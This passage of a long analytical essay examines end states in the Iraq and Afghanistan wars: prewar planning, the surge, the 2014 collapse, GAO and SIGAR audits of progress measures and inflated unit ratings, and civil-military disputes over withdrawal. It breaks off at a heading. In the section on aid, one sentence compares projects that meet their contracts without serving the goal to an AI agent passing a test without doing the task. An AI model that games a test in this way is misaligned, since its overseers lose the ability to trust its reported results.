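Franks tried to get a decision by putting guesses into his briefings and waiting for a reaction. In December 2001 he told Bush that the mission included setting up a provisional Iraqi government, and Bush neither confirmed nor rejected it. In August 2002 his staff assumed in its slides that the State Department would promote such a government before the invasion. That month he also included the phrase "military administration" as a deliberate provocation, and still got no decision.

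In January 2003, with troops already in their final rehearsals, officials settled on a broad plan that started with an advisory council, followed by a census, local elections, a constitution and finally national elections. They expected this to take years, during which foreigners would have to do much of the governing. The office for that work, led by the retired general Jay Garner, was created on 20 January, two months before the invasion.

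Planners expected the Iraqi police to stay at their posts. *After Saddam* (2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Army, found that staff at the headquarters for land forces assumed a working local police force when they calculated how many brigades they would need to keep order. The calculation also included only units already available. Planners thought that Iraqi divisions which surrendered could soon help with security too.

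These expectations had some basis. Douglas Feith, who ran the Pentagon's policy office, cites his sources in the "Final Preparations for War and its Aftermath" notes to his memoir, *War and Decision* (2008). Central Command drew on a January 2003 intelligence paper when it proposed to use Iraq's "well-rooted police and judiciary systems" once their Ba'athist leaders had gone. But a Pentagon plan for public order, which Feith put on the book's website, still listed as an open issue whether the civil police could keep order at all.

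Tony Blair, the British prime minister, told Bush on 24 January 2003 that the biggest risk was fighting among Iraqis, according to the Iraq Inquiry. By mid-February some of the land forces' planners had concluded that the campaign "would produce conditions at odds with meeting the strategic objectives". The invasion was meant to break the regime's means of control, and if it succeeded quickly, the troops would be in the wrong places to replace them. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, the land commander, kept his combat plan because the Iraqi army was the more immediate threat and he had too few troops to prepare for both. He also ordered a separate plan for the aftermath, Eclipse II. Albert Whitley, the British general who led that work, later told the Iraq Inquiry that it had some local effect but was "inadequate".

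### What held in May 2003

American troops took Baghdad in early April, and on 1 May Bush announced the end of major combat. The regime was gone, Iraq's borders were intact and its army threatened nobody. The large numbers of refugees that aid agencies had prepared for never came. Inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so one of the conditions the Americans went to war to bring about may have existed before they invaded.

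Most of the other conditions were not met, even among those listed for the earliest stage. Looters stripped ministries and damaged much of the infrastructure that the bombing had spared. There was no interim administration. In July Paul Bremer, the American who ran the occupation, created a Governing Council of Iraqis, but it had little authority. Lieutenant General William Wallace, whose corps had fought its way to Baghdad, recalled that when the Americans removed the top of the regime, "everything below it fell apart", and the guards, the bus drivers and the workers at the water and power plants all went home.

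Franks's plan called for reinforcements to keep arriving "until we are sure we've met our end-state objectives". Instead, he and Rumsfeld stopped the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other units when troops entered Baghdad. RAND found that nobody asked the planning staffs about the change. It estimated that the Army could muster about 15,000 soldiers to respond to trouble in a city of 6.2 million, or 2.4 for every thousand people. The peacekeeping forces in Bosnia and Kosovo had started with around 20 per thousand.

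The United States had not reached its own *military* end state, because the military objectives included supporting a new government and none existed. Bush was careful to announce only the end of major combat, but he spoke under a banner that read "Mission Accomplished", and many people thought the war was over.

### From a beaten army to a stable country

Removing Saddam did not require any Iraqi's agreement. His soldiers could make it slower and bloodier, but a much stronger attacker would eventually succeed.

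The next condition was order in the streets, over which the Americans still had a good deal of control. Enough soldiers can stop looting for a while, but they cannot do it everywhere for years without local police, and the police were free to stay home. Franks and his staff also disagreed about where to start. His staff thought nobody could rebuild the infrastructure without security, and Franks thought security would not come without rebuilding. Both were probably right, so the Americans faced the same kind of circular problem as the builders of Afghan roads.

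Establishing a government was even harder, because Bremer could appoint one but could not make Iraqis accept it. Kurdish parties had run their own region since 1991 and wanted to keep it. Sunni Arabs, who had dominated the old state, had to accept losing power, and the Shiite majority had to share power with the people who had oppressed them. Iran, Syria and Turkey had a stake in the outcome, and insurgents could succeed just by making the country ungovernable.

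Saddam had driven Kurds out of Kirkuk, a northern city surrounded by oil fields, and settled Arabs in their place. In an order of late April 2003, since declassified, U.S. Central Command called the result a potential "powder keg". Thousands of people were already on the move and reclaiming homes, and one Kurdish party wanted the city as the capital of an autonomous state. The city was calm when the order went out. American troops could patrol it, but they could not make Kurds and Arabs agree on who owned the houses.

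Suppose a settlement needs five groups to cooperate and each is 80 percent likely to do so. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five cooperate is 0.8^5, or about one in three. In Iraq, each group's choice depended on what the others did. Sunni insurgents bombed Shiite neighbourhoods, so Shiites turned to militias for protection, and the militias' killings gave Sunnis a reason to shelter insurgents. In February 2006 a handful of men blew up the Golden Mosque in Samarra, one of the holiest Shiite shrines, and sectarian violence grew much worse. No American action could have reduced the violence by a comparable amount.

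The last condition was an Iraq "sustained by Iraqis", which by definition the Americans could not achieve for them. Whenever the Americans took over a job to make the country more stable, Iraqis got less practice at it, as Afghan officials did when donors bypassed them.

### The strategy of November 2005

Two and a half years into the war, Bush told naval cadets that his objective was "nothing less than complete victory" and refused to set a timetable, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *June 2005 to May 2006*. The White House published its *National Strategy for Victory in Iraq* (2005) the same day. Slate (2005) thought the most remarkable thing about the strategy was that it had taken so long. A reporter in the Mail & Guardian's *White House* (2005) called it more a statement of war aims than a detailed blueprint.

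The White House defined victory in three stages, each with several conditions. The table covers most of them.

| Condition | Who could bring it about or block it | Could an observer check it? | Would it last without American help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Short term:* steady progress against terrorists | American and Iraqi forces; insurgents could reverse it | Partly. One can count attacks, but "steady" has no threshold | It is a direction, so there is nothing to last |
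| *Short term:* political milestones | Iraqi parties and voters | Yes, an election happens or it doesn't | Each is a single event |
| *Short term:* new security forces | Mostly the Americans, who trained and equipped them | Numbers yes, loyalty no | Only if Baghdad pays them and leads them well |
| *Medium term:* Iraqis lead on security | American commanders, who could hand over; Iraqi commanders, who had to cope | The handover yes, the coping no | Unknown until the help stops |
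| *Medium term:* a fully constitutional government | Iraqi parties, above all the losers of elections | Mostly | Only if the losers keep accepting the result |
| *Longer term:* a peaceful, united, stable and secure country | Every armed group, and the neighbours | Only over years | It has to, or the condition has not been met |
| *Longer term:* a full partner in the war on terrorism | Whoever governs Iraq | By vague signs | Depends on who governs |

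The conditions towards the bottom of the table are closer to what Bush wanted but harder for his army to bring about. If planners include only conditions they control, such as the number of battalions trained, they can meet every one and still miss the aim, but if they write down the aim itself, commanders have no way to achieve it.

The White House responded by defining the short-term stage as steady progress. Iraq could make steady progress for decades, so this stage has no clear end point, the same fault as the 2009 mission statement in Afghanistan, with its orders to "reduce" and "support". It is also very easy to pass. The Ashbrook Center's *Strength and Constancy*, a favourable review, described the strategy as "looking pretty good" and discussed the short-term stage under the heading "The Successes Continue".

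Iraq was succeeding by the measure in the strategy that was easiest to check. Iraqis approved a constitution in October 2005 and elected a parliament in December, both on schedule. These milestones were supposed to represent agreement among Iraqis, but that agreement was falling apart. Most Sunni Arabs had voted against the constitution, and the Samarra bombing came two months after the election.

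The strategy opened with an earlier statement by Bush that the United States had "no intention of determining the precise form of Iraq's new government". He said that choice belonged to the Iraqi people, but that America would make sure one brutal dictator did not replace another. He could keep both promises only if Iraqis chose a government close to the one he hoped for, and not one that favoured one sect or leaned towards Iran.

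Publishing conditions that other people can block also gives those people leverage. *A System Under Strain* (2023), an article by the American infantry officer Orsini, argues that in Iraq and Afghanistan the United States struggled to name termination criteria without weakening its bargaining position. An insurgent who reads that the Americans will leave once Iraq is peaceful knows that violence can keep them there or make their stay look hopeless. A Shiite politician who depends on American protection has a reason not to be ready too soon.

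The wording of the goal stayed fairly steady throughout. In January 2007 the White House described it as a unified, democratic, federal Iraq that could govern, defend and sustain itself, and the Pentagon used almost the same words in September 2008. One requirement did become stricter. In 2003 Iraq only had to stop supporting terrorism, but from 2005 it had to be a partner or an ally in the war against terrorism.

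### What the surge could and could not do

At the end of 2006 General George Casey, the American commander in Iraq, concluded that his forces were failing to achieve their objectives in security, governance, economic development and communication, according to a history from the U.S. Army Center of Military History. In January 2007 Bush announced a "surge" of five army brigades and several thousand marines. Troops moved out of large bases into small outposts among the population, and General David Petraeus replaced Casey.

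The surge was a more careful attempt to link the conditions the military could influence to those it could not dictate. American troops would reduce the violence so that Iraqi leaders could reach a political settlement. Petraeus also expected that if his troops weakened al-Qaeda in Iraq, the Sunni extremist group behind many of the worst bombings, Shiites would have less need of the militia of Moqtada al-Sadr, a radical cleric. In 2008 Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, himself a Shiite, sent Iraqi troops against that militia with American support.

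Violence fell steeply. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that 23,333 Iraqi civilians were killed in 2007, 6,362 in 2008 and 1,600 in 2011. It does not explain how the deaths were counted, and other tallies differ, but Dale also found that most observers saw a marked improvement from mid-2007. American deaths fell too. The site lists 4,484 American soldiers who died, 577 of them after 2007.

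It is less clear how much of this the surge caused. Sunni tribes in Anbar, the western province where the insurgency was strongest, had begun to turn against al-Qaeda in 2006, before Bush sent the extra troops. The Americans encouraged the change and later paid tens of thousands of mostly Sunni guards, known as the Sons of Iraq, to protect their own neighbourhoods. Even the security gains therefore depended partly on Iraqis' own choices. The gains would last only if Maliki's government took over the payroll and trusted these men, many of them former insurgents. It was slow to give them the permanent jobs it had promised.

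Some political progress did follow. Iraq held peaceful provincial elections in 2009, and Maliki had shown that he would fight a Shiite militia. Congress had written 18 benchmarks into law to track such progress. But in the 2010 national election, the coalition that most Sunnis supported won slightly more seats than Maliki's, and he still remained prime minister after months of bargaining.

Judgments of the surge depend heavily on when people made them. In a monograph for the Army War College, Metz (2010) credited it with turning potential disaster into "possible—perhaps probable—strategic success". The Army's official study, *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, which Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues edited and finished in 2018, is much bleaker. It concludes that the only apparent winner was "an emboldened and expansionist" Iran, as reported in Military Times' *Army's long-awaited Iraq war study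 finds Iran was the only winner* (2019). Iran had been able to influence the result from the start, and no American objective had depended on defeating it.

### The test of 2014

American forces lowered their flag in Baghdad on 15 December 2011, and the last of them left within days, under an agreement Bush signed in 2008. On paper, Iraq then met the conditions of Phase IVc. It had an elected national government and a constitution, and its own forces kept order.

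That situation held for about two and a half years. The day after the last convoy crossed into Kuwait, Maliki's government issued an arrest warrant for Tariq al-Hashimi, the vice president and a leading Sunni politician. Sunni protests spread a year later, and in 2013 security forces killed dozens of people while breaking one up. Meanwhile, what remained of al-Qaeda in Iraq grew strong in Syria's civil war and became the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL). In June 2014 ISIL took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, from a much larger Iraqi garrison, which fled. Obama sent advisers that month and began air strikes in August. Hooker and Collins's *Lessons Encountered* (2015), an official study of both wars, describes a campaign that the United States had formally ended and then resumed.

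The Syrian civil war partly excuses the failure in Iraq, because it made ISIL far stronger and no planner in 2003 could have foreseen it. Even so, a self-regulating situation would have had to survive unrest in neighbouring countries. The new Iraqi army's collapse in Mosul is harder to excuse, because American officials had treated that army as their way out of the war. They had counted and trained its soldiers, but had much less say over whom Maliki promoted to command them.

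The failure wasn't complete, however. Baghdad did not fall, the constitution survived, and in the autumn of 2014 another Shiite politician, Haider al-Abadi, lawfully replaced Maliki. By the end of 2017 Iraqi forces had retaken the cities with a great deal of outside air support, restoring the territorial integrity that had been one of Central Command's original conditions.

### Whether the aim was attainable

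Many people who fought or ran the war think that a stable, self-governing Iraq was possible and that the United States wasted the chance. Some blame early decisions. Bremer said that having more troops from the start was "the one thing that would have improved the situation". Before the war, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, had told Congress that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, called that "wildly off the mark" and said it was hard to imagine that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war. In May 2003 Bremer dissolved the Iraqi army, which sent hundreds of thousands of armed and trained men home without jobs.

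This argument is strong for the first months. The Americans chose how many troops to send, when to stop sending them and whether to keep the Iraqi army, so these failures were within their control. Looting on that scale may also have alienated Iraqis who might otherwise have cooperated. The argument is weaker for the aim as a whole. As Dale points out, the number of troops means little until somebody has decided what they are to do. And by the Kosovo standard, Iraq would have needed about 526,000 soldiers, more than the entire active-duty US Army. If the aim required forces that no government would commit, the US government could not have achieved it.

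Senator John McCain and other critics of Obama instead blamed the 2011 withdrawal. They argued that the surge had won the war and that a few thousand troops, had they stayed, would have steadied the Iraqi army and restrained Maliki. The timing of the warrant for al-Hashimi gives this argument some weight. American officers had spent years as go-betweens for Iraqi factions, and nobody took over that job.

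But Obama could not decide alone to keep troops in Iraq. He wanted the Iraqi parliament to guarantee them legal immunity, and Iraqi leaders would not put that to a vote, so even the residual force depended on Iraqis. It is also unclear how far a few thousand trainers could have restrained a prime minister whom 150,000 troops had not always restrained. And if Iraq needed American troops to keep it stable, it had not reached the end state in the 2003 plan, which was an Iraq that Iraqis could sustain. McCain answered that the United States had kept troops in Germany, Japan and South Korea for decades and that nobody called those wars unfinished. He may have been right that this was the better policy, but it would have meant telling the public in 2003 that the plan was to stay, and Bush had promised not to remain a day longer than necessary.

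## Measuring progress towards an end state

Officials could not directly observe whether a country was stable or its people were secure. To report how close Iraq or Afghanistan was to its end state, they counted things they could see, such as attacks, trained battalions and new laws. They used these counts as evidence of stability and security, but even an accurate count could be poor evidence.

### From a condition to a report

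Suppose the end state for a district includes a secure population. The staff first chooses indicators, measurable things that should change as people become safer. It might count attacks, shops that stay open after dark, or roadside bombs that villagers point out to the police. Then it sets a target, say fewer than five attacks a month. The battalion in the district collects the numbers, and each headquarters above it combines them with figures from other areas, until someone in the capital sees a map with the district coloured green or red.

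Attacks can fall because the insurgents have lost, because they have won and have nobody left to fight, or because the battalion has stopped patrolling. Nobody can tell which from the number alone. The target is also a guess, since no theory shows that five attacks a month is safe and six is not. The battalion commander knows his superiors will judge him by the figures, so he has a reason to leave out doubtful incidents. If the figures still miss the target, headquarters can change the target or the definition of an attack, and the district will turn green on the map although nobody there is safer.

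The US Army had already faced this problem in Vietnam. Its commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so they counted bodies. High counts helped officers' careers, and some officers inflated them or included dead civilians. Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of how long North Vietnam was willing to keep fighting.

### The 18 benchmarks for Iraq

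The 18 benchmarks that Congress set during the surge came from commitments the Iraqi government had made since June 2006. Eight concerned laws and politics, nine security, and one spending on reconstruction. Congress told the administration to report whether progress on each was satisfactory, and told its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to report whether Iraq had met each one.

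GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007) published the grades that September. Iraq had met three benchmarks, partially met four and not met eleven. GAO had added the "partially met" grade for benchmarks that a plain yes or no did not suit. It also published the test behind every grade. For example, Iraq met a benchmark on legislation only if parliament had passed all the laws involved and the government was carrying them out.

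The three benchmarks that Iraq met were among the easiest to check. With a lot of American help, it had opened 32 of 34 planned security stations in Baghdad. It had set up committees to support the Baghdad security plan, though GAO did not assess whether they achieved anything. It had also protected the rights of minority parties in parliament, whose members told GAO that they could speak and propose laws. Outside parliament, attackers were driving religious and ethnic minorities out of the country. The State Department argued that GAO should not mention this because the benchmark covered only parties in the legislature. That was a fair reading, but it meant Iraq could meet the benchmark while the people those parties represented were fleeing.

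The benchmark on sectarian violence was much closer to the purpose of the surge, and much harder to measure. The American command counted sectarian incidents and murders and reported a fall since February. But calling a killing sectarian requires knowing the killer's motive, which was often unknown. GAO looked instead at all attacks on civilians, which had stayed about the same for six months, and at people who had fled their homes within Iraq. The Iraqi Red Crescent counted about 499,000 of these displaced people in February and 1,128,000 in July.

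The Pentagon disagreed with GAO's doubts, but GAO kept its grade of "not met". Violence did fall steeply over the following year, so the command may have spotted a real trend early. But American intelligence agencies had noted in August that conflict eased somewhat where Sunnis and Shiites had separated, because each side found it harder to reach the other. So sectarian murders can fall because militias have finished driving the other sect out of an area.

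GAO also found that fewer Iraqi army units could operate independently in July 2007 than in March. The administration attributed part of the drop to a 20 percent increase in the authorised size of units, which left a battalion with the same number of soldiers further below full strength. In 2006 the American command had made the top rating easier to reach by removing the words "fully" and "independent" from its definition, and defence officials could not tell GAO why. Anyone comparing the ratings from 2005 with those from 2007 would have struggled to separate changes in the Iraqi army from changes in the definitions.

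GAO had graded two of the four "partially met" benchmarks "not met" until the Pentagon sent it more information. One concerned the three brigades that Iraq had promised for Baghdad. According to the Pentagon, 5 of the 19 units that had served there performed well, and the rest lacked soldiers, equipment or vehicles. GAO's test for "partially met" was that some of the units were trained and ready, so five were enough. In July the administration had called progress on the same benchmark "satisfactory", a grade with no threshold, like the "steady progress" in the White House's 2005 strategy.

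### Rating the Afghan army and police

In Afghanistan, commanders needed to know which local units could fight alone. SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) examined the Capability Milestone ratings, which had been the main measure for five years. A unit with the top grade was considered able to operate independently and lost foreign supplies, protection and expertise, so units had a reason to appear less capable than they were. Yet many ratings were too high, because they relied on counts of people and equipment. Some units had all their vehicles but few trained drivers.

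In April 2010 the NATO-led command replaced these ratings with the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool. Afghan units supplied figures on staff, equipment and training every quarter. Foreign advisers then judged each unit in 14 areas, such as leadership and logistics, and gave it an overall rating. The command had revised the rating levels four times by August 2011. Its officials said that ratings had become inflated and that advisers did not understand the differences between the levels.

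The most disputed revision was to the top rating. At the start of 2011 it was "independent", meaning a unit could carry out all its missions without coalition help. By August it was "independent with advisors", which allowed the unit to call for coalition forces when necessary. *Afghanistan Security* (Johnson and Pickup, 2012), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, noted that the standard for staff and equipment had also dropped, from 85 to 75 percent of authorised levels. In April 2012 the Pentagon reported that 15 of 219 army units and 39 of 435 police units held the new top rating. It acknowledged that the revised standards, and the end of some checks on the ratings, explained part of the increase.

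The command in Kabul disagreed with GAO. The blog emptywheel quotes the command's reply that a change in title does not "equal a change in definition", and The Express Tribune reports that an unnamed defence official called the new standards "more realistic, but not less rigorous". The command had a point about the system as a whole, since SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), a later audit, found that the overall standards had stayed mostly the same and that some thresholds had risen. For one police rating, the share of officers required to have basic training rose from a third to half. But GAO was right about the top rating, because a unit that may call for foreign help has not shown that it can manage without it. Washington needed to know whether units could manage alone before it could withdraw.

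The 2014 audit also lists the ratings for each quarter from January 2012 to July 2013. The table compares the first and last quarters, using percentages calculated from SIGAR's counts.

| | Army, Jan–Apr 2012 | Army, Apr–Jul 2013 | Police, Jan–Apr 2012 | Police, Apr–Jul 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top rating | 20 | 93 | 65 | 64 |
| Any lower rating | 180 | 102 | 277 | 52 |
| Not assessed | 4 | 121 | 24 | 401 |
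| Top rating, as share of assessed units | 10% | 48% | 19% | 55% |
| Top rating, as share of all units | 10% | 29% | 18% | 12% |

The number of police units with the top rating fell by one, but their share of the assessed units nearly tripled because the coalition was withdrawing its advisers and most police units no longer got a rating. An official could have made the police force look transformed by leaving out the row for unassessed units. The army's improvement looks more reliable because advisers rated about as many units at the end (195) as at the start (200), though nobody knows how the other 121 would have scored.

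The command's checks also favoured leaving ratings alone. New advisers tended to rate units lower than their predecessors had, which officials attributed to newcomers not having seen the earlier observations. Some regional commanders reviewed assessments to prevent drops that the advisers had not justified. Headquarters reviewed every assessment that changed a rating but didn't have the staff to review the rest, so an adviser who repeated the last rating would attract no attention.

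In July 2013 the command replaced the system because senior leaders found it hard to read, inconsistent and not useful. Officials admitted that as the advisers left, they would have to rely more on the Afghans' own reports and would have less confidence in the assessments. The public soon lost access to the ratings too, because NATO classified them, according to The World's *NATO has suddenly classified details Afghan military and police capabilities* (2016). The same article cites a Pentagon report that the Afghan army had lost 34.4 percent of its soldiers in the year to November 2013. A unit losing soldiers that fast could be well staffed and trained when the advisers rated it and much weaker a few months later.

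SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes the American goal as an "independent, self-sustaining force". The command had dropped "independent" as a separate rating ten years before that force collapsed.

### Who held the districts

From late 2015 the NATO mission's regional commanders also judged whether each of Afghanistan's 407 districts was controlled or influenced by the government, controlled or influenced by the insurgents, or contested. The government's share fell from 72 percent in November 2015 to 54 percent in October 2018, according to KUOW's *The U.S. public will no longer have a key data point*.

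The boundaries between the categories were a matter of judgment. In July 2018 the military counted 226 districts as the government's, 49 as the Taliban's and 132 as contested. Long War Journal's *Afghanistan watchdog* counted 145, 52 and 199. The two counts nearly agree on the Taliban's districts and differ mainly over how weak the government could be in a district before that district counted as contested. The government held more than half of the country's districts by the military's count, but little more than a third by the independent one.

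The mission then stopped its quarterly tally of districts. SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019) reproduces the mission's explanation that the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to the commander. This may have been true, since American diplomats were negotiating with the Taliban in Qatar and a general preparing for a political settlement has less use for such a tally. But the mission also said it had no other product that gave the command this information, which would have mattered a great deal to anyone asking whether the Afghan government could survive a settlement.

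John Sopko, who led SIGAR, objected that the Afghans, the Taliban and the American military all knew who held the districts, and only American taxpayers did not, according to Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent*. SIGAR noted in a summary, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Latest SIGAR Quarterly Report Now Online* (2019), that the figures had been the mission's only unclassified measure that consistently tracked changes in security. The mission didn't replace this awkward measure with a better one, which suggests that three years of bad news made the figures easier to give up.

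### "Doing the wrong thing perfectly"

Aid programmes had the same problem, and SIGAR has documented it in most detail. The title of SIGAR's *The Risk of Doing the Wrong Thing Perfectly* (2021) refers to a project that completes everything in its contract without serving any wider goal, much as an AI agent can pass a test without doing the task. Officials would usually call such a project a success. They could easily confirm that a contractor had built a school, but had more difficulty finding out whether children were learning in it or whether it had persuaded their parents to support the government. SIGAR found that agencies mostly tracked what they put in and what contractors delivered, and often did not check what changed as a result.

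One USAID-funded farming project was meant to reduce the growing of opium poppy. While the project was running, its managers dropped the indicators directly related to poppy, so they could report on everything except the project's purpose.

People also reported on their own work, and agencies often hired the company running a programme to monitor it. One former USAID official described a business in Kandahar that sold contractors photographs of projects with false location data, so that they could bill for work they had not done. In an evaluation of an American programme to improve Afghan prisons, nearly all the officers and managers thought that inmates were treated humanely. Only 61 percent of the inmates agreed, and 14 percent said that guards had physically abused them. The evaluators also found that prisons with more training scored lower on humane treatment. They suggested plausible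 reasons, such as managers who had learned the standards but could not meet them, but SIGAR points out that they then recommended more training.

Officials measured success by money spent partly because spending was the easiest thing to monitor. A USAID official told SIGAR that Congress always asked whether the agency had spent the money and rarely asked about the effects. Judged by spending, the programmes that paid Afghans for day labour in Helmand province were doing very well. They spent so much that the local economy grew to three or four times its size, and some teachers left their schools because the labouring jobs paid better.

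A contractor could lose its next contract, or an agency part of its budget, because of a truthful evaluation, so evaluators tended to soften their language. The people closest to a programme could often see that its strategy was wrong, but their superiors discouraged them from writing that down, because nobody at their level could fix it. Even when an evaluation was clear, the State Department needed about a year to revise or end a contract.

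SIGAR's job was to look for waste, so its examples are mostly failures and do not show how often aid worked. But its audits found the same weakness in health, education, justice, infrastructure and the security forces, so the problem is unlikely to have come from a few careless offices.

### What defenders of assessment reply

Some of these measures did help people make decisions. Commanders used the Afghan unit ratings to decide where to send scarce advisers. That required only a rough idea of which units were weaker, and GAO judged the ratings reliable enough for broad statements. Official reporting also included some bad news. In July 2007, the administration's own report on Iraq admitted unsatisfactory progress on militia control and political interference. By September, all nine brigade commanders of the Iraqi national police and 17 of its 27 battalion commanders had lost their posts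 for failing to lead or enforce non-sectarian operations. Those removals depended on someone judging the commanders' conduct, which a count of trained policemen would not have revealed.

Joint Publication 5-0 also sets a standard that many of these indicators do not meet. Indicators should be observable, relevant to the effect, objective or end state, and based on data that can be collected. They should change soon enough for a commander to respond, and the command must have the resources to gather them without excessive effort. The manual separates measures of performance, which show whether a unit carried out its task, from measures of effectiveness, which show whether the situation changed. Had officials applied that distinction strictly, they could not have counted the security stations in Baghdad, or the money spent in Helmand, as evidence that people were safer.

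Following the manual would not have solved everything. One senior American official told SIGAR that good metrics for Afghanistan were impossible. His colleagues had tried numbers of troops trained, levels of violence and control of territory, but could rely only on the number of attacks. A staff that must report every quarter will usually measure what it can observe now, even if that is less relevant to the end state.

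SIGAR accepts that measures will be imperfect. It recommends that agencies claim success only when several kinds of data support the claim, state the limits of those data, and regularly test whether their programmes have the effects they assume. Germany reviewed its aid to Afghanistan over six years and also reviewed its whole portfolio, and the two reviews gave its government a few points of reference for strategic decisions. A similar American study of stabilisation projects finished too late to help most of the projects it covered.

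The district figures are a good argument for keeping even a crude measure. They depended on the judgment of officers who had reasons to be optimistic, and an independent count put the government in a much worse position. Yet the figures still showed the government losing ground over three years, and the government fell less than three years after the last assessment.

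## Who decides when to stop: conditions, dates and politics

When the NATO mission stopped tracking who controlled Afghan districts, American diplomats were already negotiating with the Taliban about when the troops would leave, and the government's loss of territory did not slow the talks. American forces had left Iraq in 2011 because the two governments had agreed on a date, and they left Afghanistan in 2021 because President Joe Biden decided that waiting longer was pointless. No commander in either case reported that the conditions had been met and asked to withdraw, which is roughly how doctrine describes the end of an operation. Political leaders weighed the conditions against elections, casualties, money and trouble elsewhere. Often they had never quite settled what the conditions were, and officers and civilians blame each other for that.

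### Options first or end state first

Joint doctrine assumes that the president names an end state and the military then works out how to reach it. In *Civil‐Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* (2013), Janine Davidson, a former Air Force pilot who had overseen war plans as a civilian at the Pentagon, argues that this assumption explains much of the friction between presidents and generals. She calls the result a "broken dialogue" and traces it to the way officers learn to plan, though outsiders usually blame personalities. Officers wait for guidance that a president is not ready to give, and the plan they eventually produce lacks the range of options the president wanted.

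*Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) describes a circular problem. A president cannot sensibly choose between containing a civil war and ending it without knowing how many troops, how much money and how many lives each would take, but planners cannot estimate this until they know which one the president wants. General Martin Dempsey, who chaired the Joint Chiefs from 2011 to 2015, said that politicians by habit want to see options before they work out their objectives, while the military wants the objectives first. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) sides with the civilians, because political leaders almost always need to know the costs and risks before they can commit.

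Detailed planning is also slow. The Pentagon plans at four levels of detail, from a commander's rough estimate to a full operation plan that lists which units and supplies move when. Civilians may wait weeks for one workable course of action, along with sketchier "high" and "low" versions. All three usually serve the same end state, so a president who doubts the goal is offered different troop numbers but no alternative goal.

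The Pentagon began crisis planning for Syria in March 2011, as the country started to fall apart, and continued for two years, though the White House never formally said that it intended to intervene. The White House kept asking for new options as changing conditions in Syria made the old ones outdated. In 2013 Dempsey sent the Senate a short public letter with five options, ranging from training rebels to securing chemical weapons, each with its own end state, costs and risks. Davidson and colleagues think many civilians had been waiting for a document like this, even though it disappointed anyone hoping for a quick solution.

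At other times officers offered no options. James Steinberg, a deputy national security adviser under Bill Clinton, recalled that in the late 1990s the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options" against al-Qaeda, so the job went largely to the CIA. George W. Bush agonised over whether to intervene in Darfur, in western Sudan, but his military advisers would not discuss options without a formal order to plan. His civilian staff never gave the order because they expected it to leak.

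Officers reply that without an end state they cannot work out how many troops to send or in what order. Suppose a president wants to stop a massacre in a region of one million people. Flying in food and guarding an airfield might take 3,000 soldiers for a few months. Leaving the region safe under its own police would take 20,000 at the ratio used in Kosovo, 20 soldiers per thousand people. Armies usually need one unit recovering and another training for each one deployed, so the longer mission would tie up nearer 60,000 soldiers, possibly for years. The food mission needs cargo planes first, while the longer one needs a port, fuel, engineers and reservists who must have notice. Troops sent to the region would also be unavailable for plans for Korea or the Gulf.

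Civilians without military experience easily miss that combat troops need others to support them. After months of argument in 2009 over how many troops to add in Afghanistan, the Pentagon asked for another 4,500 in support roles. Barack Obama declared, "I'm done with this!" and his defence secretary, Robert Gates, later wrote that he had never come closer to resigning than on that day. PolicyEd's *Think Before You Act* (2016) argues that allies commit troops more confidently when they can see an achievable end. Officers worry that newspapers will report any rough idea they mention as the military's recommendation.

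Both sides have a good case, but the officers' case is for settling the end state before troops move, and doctrine asks for it earlier than that. Dempsey's letter suggests that planners can estimate the cost of several end states without knowing which one the president will pick. It does not show that they can do so quickly, because it drew on two years of detailed work. Leaving the matter to the generals doesn't solve the problem either. In the Gulf War of 1991, which many officers regard as the model of civilian restraint, Schwarzkopf went to the ceasefire talks without instructions.

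The same quarrel ran through the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Collins (2020), looking back at the National Defense University's study of those wars, describes senior officers, civilians and even presidents in "dysfunctional struggles". Payne (2023) argues that research on presidents who defer to the military overlooks their other strategies, such as bargaining with commanders before a disagreement becomes entrenched. Whatever the commander recommends, the final decision to stop is political. Kendrick (2018), in *Vice Versa*, an essay on joint doctrine, says that policymakers determine when a campaign is no longer worth its cost, usually over many years.

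### Three ways to leave

A government can promise to leave when certain conditions are met, promise to leave on a set date, or decide to leave regardless of conditions. Each choice changes other people's incentives.

| | The enemy | The ally | The public at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave when conditions hold | Can prolong the stay by keeping the country violent, or shorten it by lying low | Gets the most help while it is weakest | Cannot tell how long the war will last |
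| Leave on a date | Knows how long it has to hold out | Has to prepare, but may spend the time on deals with militias | Can hold the government to the date |
| Leave whatever the conditions | Has little left to bargain for | Cannot change the outcome by reforming | Gets an end, and may blame the government for what follows |

An enemy can wait out a condition for withdrawal as well as a date, though the objection is usually made only to dates. Suppose an insurgent movement has 30,000 fighters and no new recruits, and loses 25% of them in each year of open fighting but only 5% in each year of hiding. If the foreign troops will leave in two years, the movement should hide, because it will then have about 27,000 fighters left instead of about 17,000. If the troops will leave as soon as attacks fall, it should also hide, because they will leave sooner. The condition protects the allied government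 only if that government grows stronger during the quiet period.

Real insurgents have reasons to keep fighting whether or not a withdrawal date is announced. A movement that hides for two years loses villages, recruits and the credit for driving the foreigners out. It can also guess at an unannounced date by following American elections and opinion polls.

Making withdrawal depend on conditions puts the ally in an awkward position. If the Afghan army improved, the Americans would take away their planes and money, and if it stayed weak, they would remain. A minister who preferred a loyal general to a competent one therefore faced few consequences, though most Afghan officials did not deliberately keep the army weak for this reason. A fixed withdrawal date removes that protection, but it encourages reform only if the ally believes the date and has time to finish reforming before it. Otherwise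 its leaders will look after themselves.

### Iraq: the dates in the 2008 agreement

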